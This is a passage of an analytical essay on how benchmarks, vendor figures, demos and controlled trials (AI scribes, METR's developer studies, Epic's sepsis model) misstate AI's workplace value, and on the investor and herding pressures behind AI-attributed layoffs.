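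Scale also gives agents Elo ratings, which had provided some warning because newer models consistently ranked above older ones. The automation rate barely reflected this improvement because it excludes work that falls just short of acceptable.

Sehwag's advice suits decisions that a company can revisit every month, such as whether to let an agent draft a report. It is less useful for a hiring plan, because the evidence available when managers write the plan may be out of date before the board approves it.

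Reference pages can stay out of date for longer than news articles. Scale's leaderboard page still described automation as "near zero" above a table in which Fable 5 led with 15.8%. Epoch AI's page on the index still put current scores "in the low single-digit percentages" after Anthropic had published the 41.3% score. An executive's assistant who looked up the benchmark on either page could have copied the old description without knowing it was out of date.

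*Beyond the Hype*, an undated article from the United Nations University, reports that "today's AI agents" fail at 97% of real remote work tasks. This was probably accurate when the article appeared, because it presents the October 2025 paper as new, but a reader who finds it through a search engine a year later can't easily tell how old the figure is. The article also suggests citing the paper to anyone who predicts that AI will replace all remote workers within five years, though even an up-to-date score couldn't refute that prediction.

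Anyone still relying on the 2.5% from Mazeika and colleagues was off by a factor of six in July and more than 16 in November. Most of the exaggerations in the press were numerically smaller, although "real work" misdescribes both the kind and the amount of work.

### What buyers use

Little direct evidence shows how companies use benchmarks when they buy AI. In *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported that buyers used public rankings as a first filter, then relied on their own tests and their developers' opinions. People interviewed for *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), from a project at MIT, gave more weight to trust. The head of procurement at a consumer goods company said it relied heavily on recommendations from peers because so many vendors had impressive demos.

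Both studies are from 2025, cover small samples that may not be typical, and describe what buyers said they did. Neither tested whether a buyer who saw a worse score would have chosen differently. Andreessen Horowitz also invests in AI companies. Some of the tests buyers run themselves may be informal, since 15 of the 20 teams in Pan and colleagues' case studies had no benchmark of their own.

The people who compare models are often not the people who decide on jobs. A technical team may test Fable and Astra carefully on the company's own files, while the executive who freezes hiring has only a consultant's summary and a few conversations with other executives. If so, surveys of chief information officers describe the better-informed people in the process. Executives are unlikely to learn as much from using AI themselves, because those in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used it for only about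 an hour and a half a week on average.

### Inferring easy tasks from hard ones

An executive who hears that AI has proved a famous conjecture may conclude that it can handle a routine report. That inference would be sensible about a person, because someone who can do original mathematics can almost always follow a style guide. Employers rely on the same kind of inference when they hire graduates for work unrelated to their degrees.

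Success at hard problems is a much less reliable sign of competence at ordinary work in AI than in people. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge had used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, and released it in November 2026. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that GPT-6 Astra had helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Yet in November, Hong found that none of six leading models met Epoch's standard for an employee when doing Epoch's ordinary work.

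In *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people make such inferences. They showed participants whether a person or a language model had answered one question correctly, then asked whether the same person or model would get another question right. They collected about 19,000 of these judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. People generalised consistently, so software could predict which questions they would trust a model to answer.

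The researchers then scored models on the questions that people would choose to give them, which depends on how much a mistake costs. If a right answer is worth $1 and a wrong one costs $9, using the model makes sense only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right. When mistakes were costly, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones, because GPT-4's correct answers led people to trust it with other questions, some of which it got wrong. People trusted weaker models with fewer questions.

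The result is for GPT-4, which is long obsolete, and for benchmark questions rather than office work. It could still apply to newer models because it depends on the gap between what people expect and what a model can do. That gap can be larger for a better model if its more impressive successes raise expectations further.

*Human Learning about AI Performance* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found experimental evidence for one cause of the mismatch, which is that people assume the same tasks are hard for AI as for humans. They therefore conclude too much from its successes on problems that are hard for people and from its failures on problems that are easy for people. An executive impressed by an AI's mathematical proof makes the first mistake, and a sceptic who decides an agent can't be trusted with a database because it mangled some footnotes makes the second.

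In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that models tended to fail more often on questions that people found harder. But larger models still got some easy questions wrong, so users could not safely skip checking answers at any level of difficulty.

Success in one field is some evidence about others. Fable 5.2 beat Fable 5.1 in every row of Anthropic's table where both have scores, from coding to robotics to freelance projects. Anthropic chose the rows, but gains that broad make it reasonable to expect a model that improves at mathematics to improve somewhat at office work too. An executive still can't tell from them how well the model will do that work.

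### Misreading a 50% time horizon

A time horizon of ten hours at 50% means that an agent fails about half of the tasks that take a human ten hours. A manager could mistake the ten hours for the agent's running time and conclude that it can be left alone for a working day.

The length of task that an agent completes dependably is far shorter. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), models' 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as their 50% horizons. METR's curve is logistic, so the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

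*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% horizon of *h*/5 implies that *k* is ln 4/ln 5, or about 0.86. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the curve gives:

| Required success rate | Longest task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 90% | 47 minutes |
| 95% | 20 minutes |
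| 99% | 3 minutes |

The ratio of five comes from models that are well over a year old, and newer ones may have a different curve. The bottom rows are also extrapolations. To measure a 99% success rate directly, testers would need hundreds of short tasks with almost no faulty ones, because one broken task in a hundred would by itself cause a 1% failure rate.

The relevant row depends on the decision. In the earlier cost example with invented figures, an agent working without review had to succeed 82% of the time to cost less than a person. A company in that position should plan around tasks of just under two hours, even if the announced figure was ten.

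## Demos, vendor figures and user impressions against controlled trials

Executives also judge AI by watching demos, reading vendors' figures and asking employees whether it saves them time. A controlled trial instead compares work done with and without the tool, ideally by assigning people or tasks at random. Trials have often measured a much smaller benefit than vendors advertised or users perceived, and occasionally a larger one.

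### What a demo can prove

A successful demo shows that an agent can do a task at least once. That is sometimes enough, as when a mathematician needs a single proof that a computer can check. But a company that wants an agent to process insurance claims needs to know how often it will succeed, and a demo is a poor guide to that.

One reason is that the audience doesn't see the failed attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds on 30% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. A presenter who records ten attempts has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of getting at least one success. Even an agent that succeeds on only 5% of attempts will usually succeed at least once in 50.

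| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% |
| 30% | 97% | Almost 100% |

A buyer learns almost nothing from the best of ten recordings about whether an agent succeeds 30% or 90% of the time, because either agent would almost certainly have produced at least one success. The buyer learns more from a single live attempt at a task they brought along, since the better agent is three times as likely to succeed. With three such tasks, it is 27 times as likely to succeed at all of them.

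Agents' failures cluster in certain jobs, so retrying may not help with a task the agent can't do. But a presenter can still produce a successful demo by trying ten tasks and showing one that works. An agent that can do only three kinds of job in ten will look flawless to an audience that sees just those three, even in live demos with no retries.

Demos also leave out the vague requests and missing context of daily work. If the agent goes wrong, a presenter who knows how it behaves can correct it with a well-chosen follow-up, so the result partly reflects the presenter's skill. This need not be dishonest, since anyone with half an hour to show a product will pick something that works.

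### Two cases from the Federal Trade Commission

In August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed a complaint against Air AI. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) counts it as the FTC's twelfth case since 2024 over "AI-washing", meaning exaggerated claims about AI.

According to the FTC, Air AI sold business coaching, licences to resell its services, and a "conversational AI" that it said could replace human customer service representatives. Some buyers reportedly lost as much as $250,000. The complaint, as DLA Piper quotes it, alleges that the product was almost unusable because buyers had to write answers in advance to every question a caller might ask. Such a system could still give a convincing demo, because the presenter needs answers only to the questions that will come up.

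Air AI and the FTC settled in March 2026, so no court decided whether the product could do what the company said. The settlement bans Air AI from marketing business opportunities and includes an $18 million judgment, most of which it won't have to pay because it doesn't have the money (MLex, *Air AI, owners settle with US FTC over allegedly deceptive practices*, 2026). The charges were about misleading promises of growth, earnings and refunds (National Law Review, *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges*, 2026). The case therefore offers limited guidance on how far a seller may go in claiming that AI can replace staff.

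The FTC brought a case against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing put the tool's accuracy on general-purpose text at 53%. If half of the test texts were AI-written, that is hardly better than a coin toss. Workado had said it developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model could classify only academic writing effectively. The final order, as the FTC describes it, bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them.

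### Five minutes per visit

A vendor's figure can also be true but misleading. Some of the best evidence comes from tests of AI scribes in real clinics. A scribe listens to a consultation and drafts a note, which the doctor corrects and signs.

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) compares what people expected of AI tools with what researchers later measured. In one example, Microsoft advertised its scribe, DAX Copilot, as saving an average of five minutes per encounter.

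*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). For two months from November 2024, 238 physicians in 14 specialties used DAX, used a rival called Nabla, or wrote their notes as usual. Nabla cut the time physicians spent in notes by 9.5% compared with the usual-care group, with a 95% interval from 1.8% to 17.2%. DAX cut it by 1.7%, which was not statistically significant, but the interval ran from a 9.4% saving to a 5.9% increase, so the trial doesn't rule out a saving. The two products' intervals overlap, so the trial is only modest evidence that Nabla is better.

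A saving of five minutes would have been remarkable, because doctors may not spend much longer than that on a note without a scribe. Lobentanzer cites a study of DAX in which documentation took 5.3 minutes per patient before doctors used the scribe, and a study of another product, Abridge, in which it took 5.1 minutes per note. DAX saved about 46 seconds and Abridge about 57. In the DAX study, doctors also spent more time on records after hours. Lobentanzer suggests that vendors' figures cover more of a doctor's work than note-writing. That may be right, but a hospital that scheduled appointments on the assumption that each visit would be five minutes shorter would have run late.

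Much of the shortfall at UCLA came from doctors not using the tools. They used DAX in 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%, and about 15% of the doctors with a scribe never used it. The trial's result averages over all the doctors, whether or not they used their scribe. If Nabla saved time only in the visits where doctors used it, it cut note time in those visits by about 32% (9.5% divided by 0.295). *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found a similar reduction of 28%, or 73 seconds per encounter, when emergency doctors used a scribe. That study was not randomised, so the encounters with a scribe may have been easier to document.

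AI scribes saved much more time in simulated consultations. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, they cut documentation time by 69%, though they did not significantly shorten the whole consultation. If doctors in real clinics got the same 69% but used the scribe in only 29.5% of visits, the average cut would be about 20%, roughly twice what UCLA measured for Nabla. This rough comparison suggests that non-use explains most of the difference between the simulation and the clinic. Messier conversations and drafts that needed more correction could explain the rest.

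Other evidence is more favourable to scribes. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* summarises a randomised trial in which they saved 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) of documentation a day without making the notes worse. At UCLA, doctors with either product reported a lighter task load and less exhaustion, even though DAX saved no measurable time. They knew they had a scribe, which may have affected their answers. A hospital worried about losing tired doctors might reasonably buy DAX to reduce exhaustion, but Microsoft's five-minute figure would be the wrong justification.

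Microsoft's more specific figures are also easier to believe. Healthcare IT News' *Ambient AI doesn't improve efficiency across the board, study finds* cites the company's report that clinicians at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago spent 24% less time drafting notes with DAX. The tool was used there in at least half of patient encounters, well above the rate at UCLA. The same article describes a study that concluded widespread use of DAX "in its current form" was unlikely to bring appreciable gains. Both findings can be right if only the doctors who readily adopt the tool benefit from it.

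### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies record software to more than half of US hospitals, and hundreds of them have used its model to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In a well-documented case, an outside test of the model, which is not an agent, contradicted Epic's own figure.

Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, which gives each patient a sepsis risk score. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1.

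External validation is a test by someone other than the maker, on data the maker didn't choose. University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospitals and reported an AUROC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. This means that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model ranked the patient without sepsis higher 37% of the time, compared with the 17–24% that Epic's figures imply.

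An AUROC doesn't measure how useful the alerts would be to staff. At the threshold tested, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had already started treating many of the flagged patients who had sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 patients flagged.

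Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap between the two AUROCs in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use, and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh doesn't think Epic's analysis is wrong, but he believes its definition isn't the one that matters to hospitals and patients.

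Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the findings. The 0.63 figure also does not apply everywhere. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that researchers later examined more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals and found that the model's performance varied between them. Any other hospital would have to test the model on its own patients.

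Comparisons between vendors' figures and outside tests can be unfair. IBM advertised that its Watson for Oncology system agreed with a panel of cancer specialists 96% of the time, and Lobentanzer contrasts this with the 49% agreement that researchers found in Korea. But IBM's figure was for lung cancer and the Korean one was for colon cancer, and the Korean figure rises to 66% under a looser definition of agreement.

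### Doctors who felt faster

User surveys may not be a reliable check on vendor claims. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) reports on a survey of doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, who had chosen to adopt a scribe. Of the 252 who responded, 86.5% said that it reduced the time they spent on documentation. The researchers compared each doctor's answer with the hospital's computer logs and found no significant association between the two.

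Average documentation time in the logs fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour, so the doctors were right as a group. But you couldn't tell from their answers which of them had saved time. A doctor whose time hadn't changed had an estimated 31% chance of reporting a significant decrease, compared with 43% for one who had saved 20 minutes per hour. There may be a real relationship between reported and logged savings that 252 doctors were too few to detect.

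The researchers suggest that some doctors feel faster because they no longer have to remember everything for the note. That helps them, but it doesn't free up time for another appointment. A hospital that asked its most enthusiastic users to see more patients could easily pick doctors who had saved no time. Most of the measured time savings went to doctors who had previously been slow at documentation.

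The drop of 4.9 minutes may not all be due to the scribe either, because the study had no control group. In the weeks after adoption, each additional 10% of visits with the scribe was associated with about half a minute less documentation per scheduled hour. Doctors used it in 59% of visits on average, which at that rate would account for only about three of the 4.9 minutes.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also found a difference between logs and impressions. Logged note-writing time fell by 13.6 minutes a day, while most doctors reported saving hours per week outside clinic. The logged saving adds up to a little over an hour across five days, so the two figures are closer than they sound. They also cover different activities, and the logged figure includes only heavy users.

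### METR's developer trials

Software developers misjudged their speed more seriously in a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

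The developers expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%, but it increased that time by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also expected a reduction, with economists predicting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Although the developers had just done the work themselves, a manager who relied on their reports would have got even the direction of the effect wrong. But the result is now dated. It covers a small group of experts working with tools from early 2025, and METR's later data point to the opposite effect.

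In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. By then, tools that could carry out a whole coding task had become common. The table shows how completion time changed when developers could use AI, so a negative figure means they were faster.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 experienced developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
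| From August 2025 | 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later results is statistically significant, but METR thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. A trial that leaves out the tasks where AI saves the most time will underestimate the average saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more selective. It judged the data unreliable and began redesigning the study.

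The returning developers' result is close to the 24% saving they had forecast for the first trial, although with an interval that wide, the match may be luck. Someone who bought coding tools in early 2025 because of that forecast may have been wrong about the tools available then but roughly right about those available a year later.

Self-reports have risen much faster than trial results. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the value produced were only 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on the question's wording. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as making an attractive dashboard that the project doesn't need.

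METR has some reasons to think that even the value figures are too high. Its own staff, who know the history of misjudged speed-ups, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of at least ten times on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating. The median respondent put the gain for March 2025 at 1.3 times, though METR's first trial measured a slowdown at about that time. The trial covered different people and measured time instead of value, so the difference is only weak evidence of overestimation.

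METR has since piloted a design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), every participant had eight hours to make the same program run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone did the same task, participants couldn't hold back tasks that suited AI best. However, the result covers only one task and compares two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

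### More code, but not much more software

A company may not finish more software even when its developers write code faster. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records of engineering work at 718 firms up to March 2026, comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more batches of changes for review.

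Finished work rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Review was the bottleneck. It took longer, and a larger share of changes went back for revision. Chen and Stratton also found no significant effect on employment, and their estimate for agents rules out a fall in total staff of more than 2.9%.

Firms chose when to adopt, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. But it covers about 700,000 workers in their normal jobs, and it offers a partial explanation for the productivity paradox in finance chiefs' answers. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes a similar pattern in records of 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but review time and bugs per developer had grown several times faster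 than their output.

A developer who reports a big speed-up and an executive who can't find it in the company's output may therefore both be right. To decide how many developers to employ, the executive needs the figure for finished software.

### Trials in which AI did better than expected

Users sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. Lobentanzer describes a controlled trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which freelance developers built the same small web server. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%. The confidence interval for the measured gain is wide, from 21% to 89%, and the task was short and self-contained. Less experienced developers benefited more. In METR's first trial, experienced developers worked on large projects they already knew, which left much less for an assistant to add.

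AI tools have also raised output in ordinary workplaces. In field experiments that Lobentanzer cites, developers with Copilot completed 13–22% more batches of code changes per week at Microsoft and 8–9% more at Accenture, though these estimates are imprecise. Among 5,172 customer support workers, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average. Newer and less skilled workers gained most, while the most experienced gained little and occasionally did worse work.

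An executive who hears "15%" may plan to cut 15% of the team, but that saving exists only if the team has the same mix of beginners and veterans as the study's. If the company then stops hiring beginners, it loses the employees the tool helped most.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents improved productivity but harmed programmers' understanding. This result would look like a success in a trial that measured only completion time. The harm would appear later, when programmers had to repair code they didn't understand.

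### Why demos and pilots are still worth having

Trial results go out of date. The UCLA trial ended in January 2025, and its results appeared that November. A hospital executive who reads them in December 2026 is reading about software that is nearly two years old. A demo shows the current product, and a pilot, in which a few employees try the product in their own work, can give an answer within weeks.

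Demos and pilots also show things that an average time saving leaves out. In a demo, a nurse may notice that the screen hides the field she needs most, or an accountant may see that checking the output would mean opening six files. Pilots show whether people keep using the tool after the first week, which mattered a lot for the scribes, and can show who benefits. If only slow note-writers save time, a hospital can buy licences for them, even if a trial has found little benefit for the average doctor.

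A pilot can be as rigorous as a trial. UCLA tested two products on its own doctors in two months, and all it needed beyond an ordinary pilot was random assignment and a control group that worked as usual. An organisation that can't give everyone a licence at once could do much the same by choosing at random who gets one first.

In UCLA's trial, doctors using the AI scribe Nabla cut their documentation time by about 41 seconds, according to HealthDay, but doctors with no scribe also cut theirs by 18 seconds. The difference is 23 seconds, so a before-and-after pilot with no comparison group would have made Nabla's effect look nearly twice as large as it was.

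## Pressure from investors, boards and competitors

A pilot with a control group helps executives who want to know whether AI can do the work. But executives can gain from acting on a false claim about what AI can do, because investors, boards and colleagues judge the decision long before anyone knows whether it worked.

Suppose a company gains $10 million from an AI job cut if agents can do the work, and loses $30 million if they can't. The cut makes sense for the company only if the chance that they can is above 75%. The chief executive may see it differently. Let *w* be the executive's share of the company's gain *G* or loss *C*, *q* the chance that agents can do the work, and *R* the personal benefit of being seen to act. The executive comes out ahead if

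*w*[*qG* − (1 − *q*)*C*] + *R* > 0

With a 1% share and an *R* of $200,000, the break-even chance falls from 75% to 25%. With an *R* of $300,000 it falls to zero, and no benchmark result would change the decision. The figures are invented, but the same reasoning helps tell whether an executive is acting on incentives or out of ignorance. An executive who hasn't heard about low scores should change course on learning of them, while one with a large *R* should carry on.

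### Share prices after AI job cuts

Mark Ma and colleagues examined hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. Ma (2026) reports in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* that announcements of AI investment and AI job cuts became more frequent together. Ma's explanation is that managers who have spent heavily on AI need to show a return, and cutting labour costs is a quick way to do it.

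The correlation could also arise because AI had improved enough to justify both kinds of announcement, or merely because mentioning AI had become fashionable. Ma's article also gives no effect sizes. It is more telling that some companies began cutting jobs before they invested in AI, to free up capital for it, because AI they hadn't yet paid for can't have taken over much of their work.

If managers cut jobs to please investors, share prices ought to rise when they announce the cuts. Researchers usually test this with an event study, which compares a share's return around the announcement with the return expected from the movement of the whole market. In Ma's data, the average reaction to AI layoffs was close to zero, and more than half of the reactions were negative or close to zero. One exception was the payments company Block, whose shares jumped. Block cut about 40% of its workforce,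 or more than 4,000 people, according to *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year* (Angelo, 2026). Other chief executives are more likely to remember that jump than the average reaction, because they have never seen the average.

Goldman Sachs analysts found a slightly worse investor reaction to layoffs in late 2025. *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025) reports that most of the recent increase in layoff announcements came from companies that gave reasons investors used to like, such as automation, yet their shares fell by an average of 2%. HR Grapevine's *Companies who cut jobs for 'efficiency' underperforming market rivals, Goldman finds* (2025) describes the 2% as underperformance against the market, which would be better evidence of a negative reaction than a fall in share price alone.

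Of 23 companies that had tied layoffs to AI, 13 were trading below their announcement-day price on 15 May 2026, by about 25% on average, according to Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026), citing CNBC. But if each share had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least 13 would have fallen about one time in three. The 25% average excludes the ten companies whose shares didn't fall, and none of these figures is adjusted for overall market movements. Two of the biggest losers, Salesforce and Fiverr, sell services that investors may expect AI to replace, so their shares could have fallen without any layoffs.

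Executives who cut jobs in the hope of a higher share price have therefore mostly been disappointed. They may still feel pressure from investors. Markets used to reward restructuring, and some executives may not have noticed the change. A cut that investors already expected would cause no reaction on the day it was announced. An event study also can't show how a company's shares would have moved if it had announced nothing and investors had decided that it had no plan for AI.

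Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that employers attributed 142,393 US job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. If the share price were the main motive for these cuts, the news that investors no longer reward them should have discouraged employers from making them.

### Being wrong together

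A chief executive also has to worry about what the board will think if the decision goes wrong. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein explain why managers might copy a decision they privately think is a mistake. In their model, some managers are well informed and others are not, and nobody, including the managers, knows which are which. Well-informed managers tend to agree because they see the same evidence, while badly informed managers see only noise and agree only by chance. Employers therefore treat agreement as a sign of good information, even when the decision fails.

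Suppose two chief executives, Anna and Ben, must each decide whether AI can do their staff's work. Each has a 50% chance of being well informed. Well-informed executives all get the same signal, which is right 70% of the time, and a badly informed executive's signal is a coin toss. Anna decides first. Everyone later learns whether AI could do the work. Ben's board then assumes that both executives followed their own signals and uses Bayes' rule to estimate the chance that Ben is well informed.

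| Ben's decision | Badly informed executives guess separately | Badly informed executives follow the same headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with Anna | 64% | 55% |
| Right, alone | 47% | 70% |
| Wrong, with Anna | 53% | 41% |
| Wrong, alone | 20% | 30% |

The middle column follows Scharfstein and Stein's assumptions. If AI can't do the work, there is a 21.25% chance that both executives get it wrong, including an 11.25% chance that they do so and Ben is well informed. A board that sees them both get it wrong therefore puts the chance that Ben is well informed at 53% (11.25 divided by 21.25), compared with 47% if he is right alone. If he cares only about his reputation, he will copy Anna even when he is certain that she is wrong, so a benchmark report won't change his decision. A board that realises he is copying learns nothing from his decision and leaves its estimate at 50%, which is still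 higher than 47%.

Anna has nobody to copy, so she does better by being right. The model therefore predicts that evidence will influence the first companies to act much more than those that follow. If executives were merely unaware of the benchmarks, the evidence should influence both groups.

The last column differs only in assuming that badly informed executives all take their views from the same headlines. They then agree with each other too, so agreement is a weaker sign that an executive is well informed, and Ben gains most from being the only one who is right. Many executives hear the same forecasts and read the same consultants' summaries, so a board that thought carefully about AI might well reward dissent, but boards may not think this way.

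There is good evidence of herding in finance. Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison found in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (1999) that younger fund managers were more likely to lose their jobs if they departed from their peers' approach, and that they held more conventional portfolios.

The evidence on AI is more suggestive. Gizmodo's *99% of CEOs Expect AI-Driven Layoffs in the Next Two Years* reports that 99% of chief executives in the Mercer survey expected AI to lead to layoffs within two years. Oddly, only 32% of executives in the survey thought the workforce could combine human and machine capabilities well. Clifford quotes a colleague at Fortune who wrote that having fewer employees was becoming "a badge of honor" among the heads of large companies. Velikodny (2026), in *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*, also blames competitive pressure for companies' exaggerated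 claims about their AI.

Executives may agree about AI because they copy each other, but they would also agree if they had all seen the same good evidence. Agreeing with everyone else in a survey also carries little risk, and far more executives share the common view in their forecasts than in their plans. Only 9% of the US chief executives in KPMG's survey planned to shrink their workforce in 2026 because of AI.

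The timing of layoff announcements is a rough test of whether executives are following AI's capabilities or each other. They should cite AI more as scores rise if they are following its capabilities, and in waves if they are following each other. Challenger, Gray & Christmas told Giella that AI was "back in a big way in November after three quiet months", and that consumer goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing it. The quiet months came just after the best score on the Remote Labor Index had nearly quadrupled. That looks more like a wave than a response to scores, though companies plan layoffs well in advance and a few large employers can dominate a month's total.

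### AI as the stated reason

Some executives may credit AI with cuts they would have made anyway, because saying that AI now does the work sounds more modern than admitting they hired too many people. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) calls this practice "AI washing" or "redundancy washing" and says it often raises the share price. Ma's and Goldman's results suggest that it usually doesn't, but it might still do less harm than admitting to falling profits.

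If companies often use AI as a cover story for layoffs, those that cite it should be under more financial strain than their rivals. There is no particular reason to expect this if executives simply don't know about the benchmarks, since that can happen at healthy companies too. Goldman's analysts found that companies with recent layoffs had faster growth in capital spending, debt and interest costs than comparable companies in the same industries, and slower profit growth. They suggested that the real motive for the layoffs might have been to offset these costs. However, their sample covered recent layoffs in general, not just those attributed to AI, and a company short of money also has more reason to try genuine labour-saving technology.

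Benchmark scores are irrelevant when a company cuts jobs to pay for data centres or other AI investment, because it needs the money whether or not agents can replace the people who left.

If companies instead cite AI because they over-hired in the past, those that grew fastest during the pandemic should now cite it most often, however little they used it. Researchers could check this against public headcounts.

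A cover story should also change with the audience. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers who file notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to it, and to name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none ticked the box, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reports that these companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which have discussed adopting AI tools. If each company had independently had a 3% chance of ticking the box, the chance of getting no ticks from 160 would have been under 1%.

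An executive who sincerely believed that AI had replaced the staff would presumably have ticked the box, but there are more innocent reasons to leave it empty. The state added the question without changing the underlying law, so employers may doubt that they have to answer. The form doesn't define automation, and employers may be unsure whether it has to be the only cause of the job cuts. A company that cuts jobs in anticipation of AI can also truthfully leave the box empty, because no automation has happened yet. The empty boxes therefore count against claims that AI has already taken over the work, but not against claims that executives expect it to.

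A new California law will provide a better test. It was signed on 30 September 2026 and requires employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The law takes effect in July 2027, and Giella reports that the state will publish quarterly totals. Anyone will then be able to compare what a company tells investors with what it tells the state. Knowing this, some companies may stop mentioning AI to investors.

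Workforce growth among companies that adopted AI is weak evidence about whether a particular company is honest when it blames AI for layoffs. The Jerusalem Post's *The dirty trick behind the massive tech layoffs* argues that chief executives are blaming AI falsely, because companies that adopted it intensively grew their workforce by 10%. That seems to be Ramp's figure, which comes from matching companies' spending records with workforce data, as Wood (2026) describes in *AI Isn't Killing Jobs*. But the companies that grew may not be the ones that blamed AI for layoffs.

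### False claims to investors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has punished some companies for false claims about AI. It settled its first such cases in March 2024, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Delphia had claimed to use AI to predict which companies were "about to make it big", and Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found the statements false and misleading. The two firms paid a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the charges, according to Reuters' *US SEC fines two investment advisers over AI claims* (2024).

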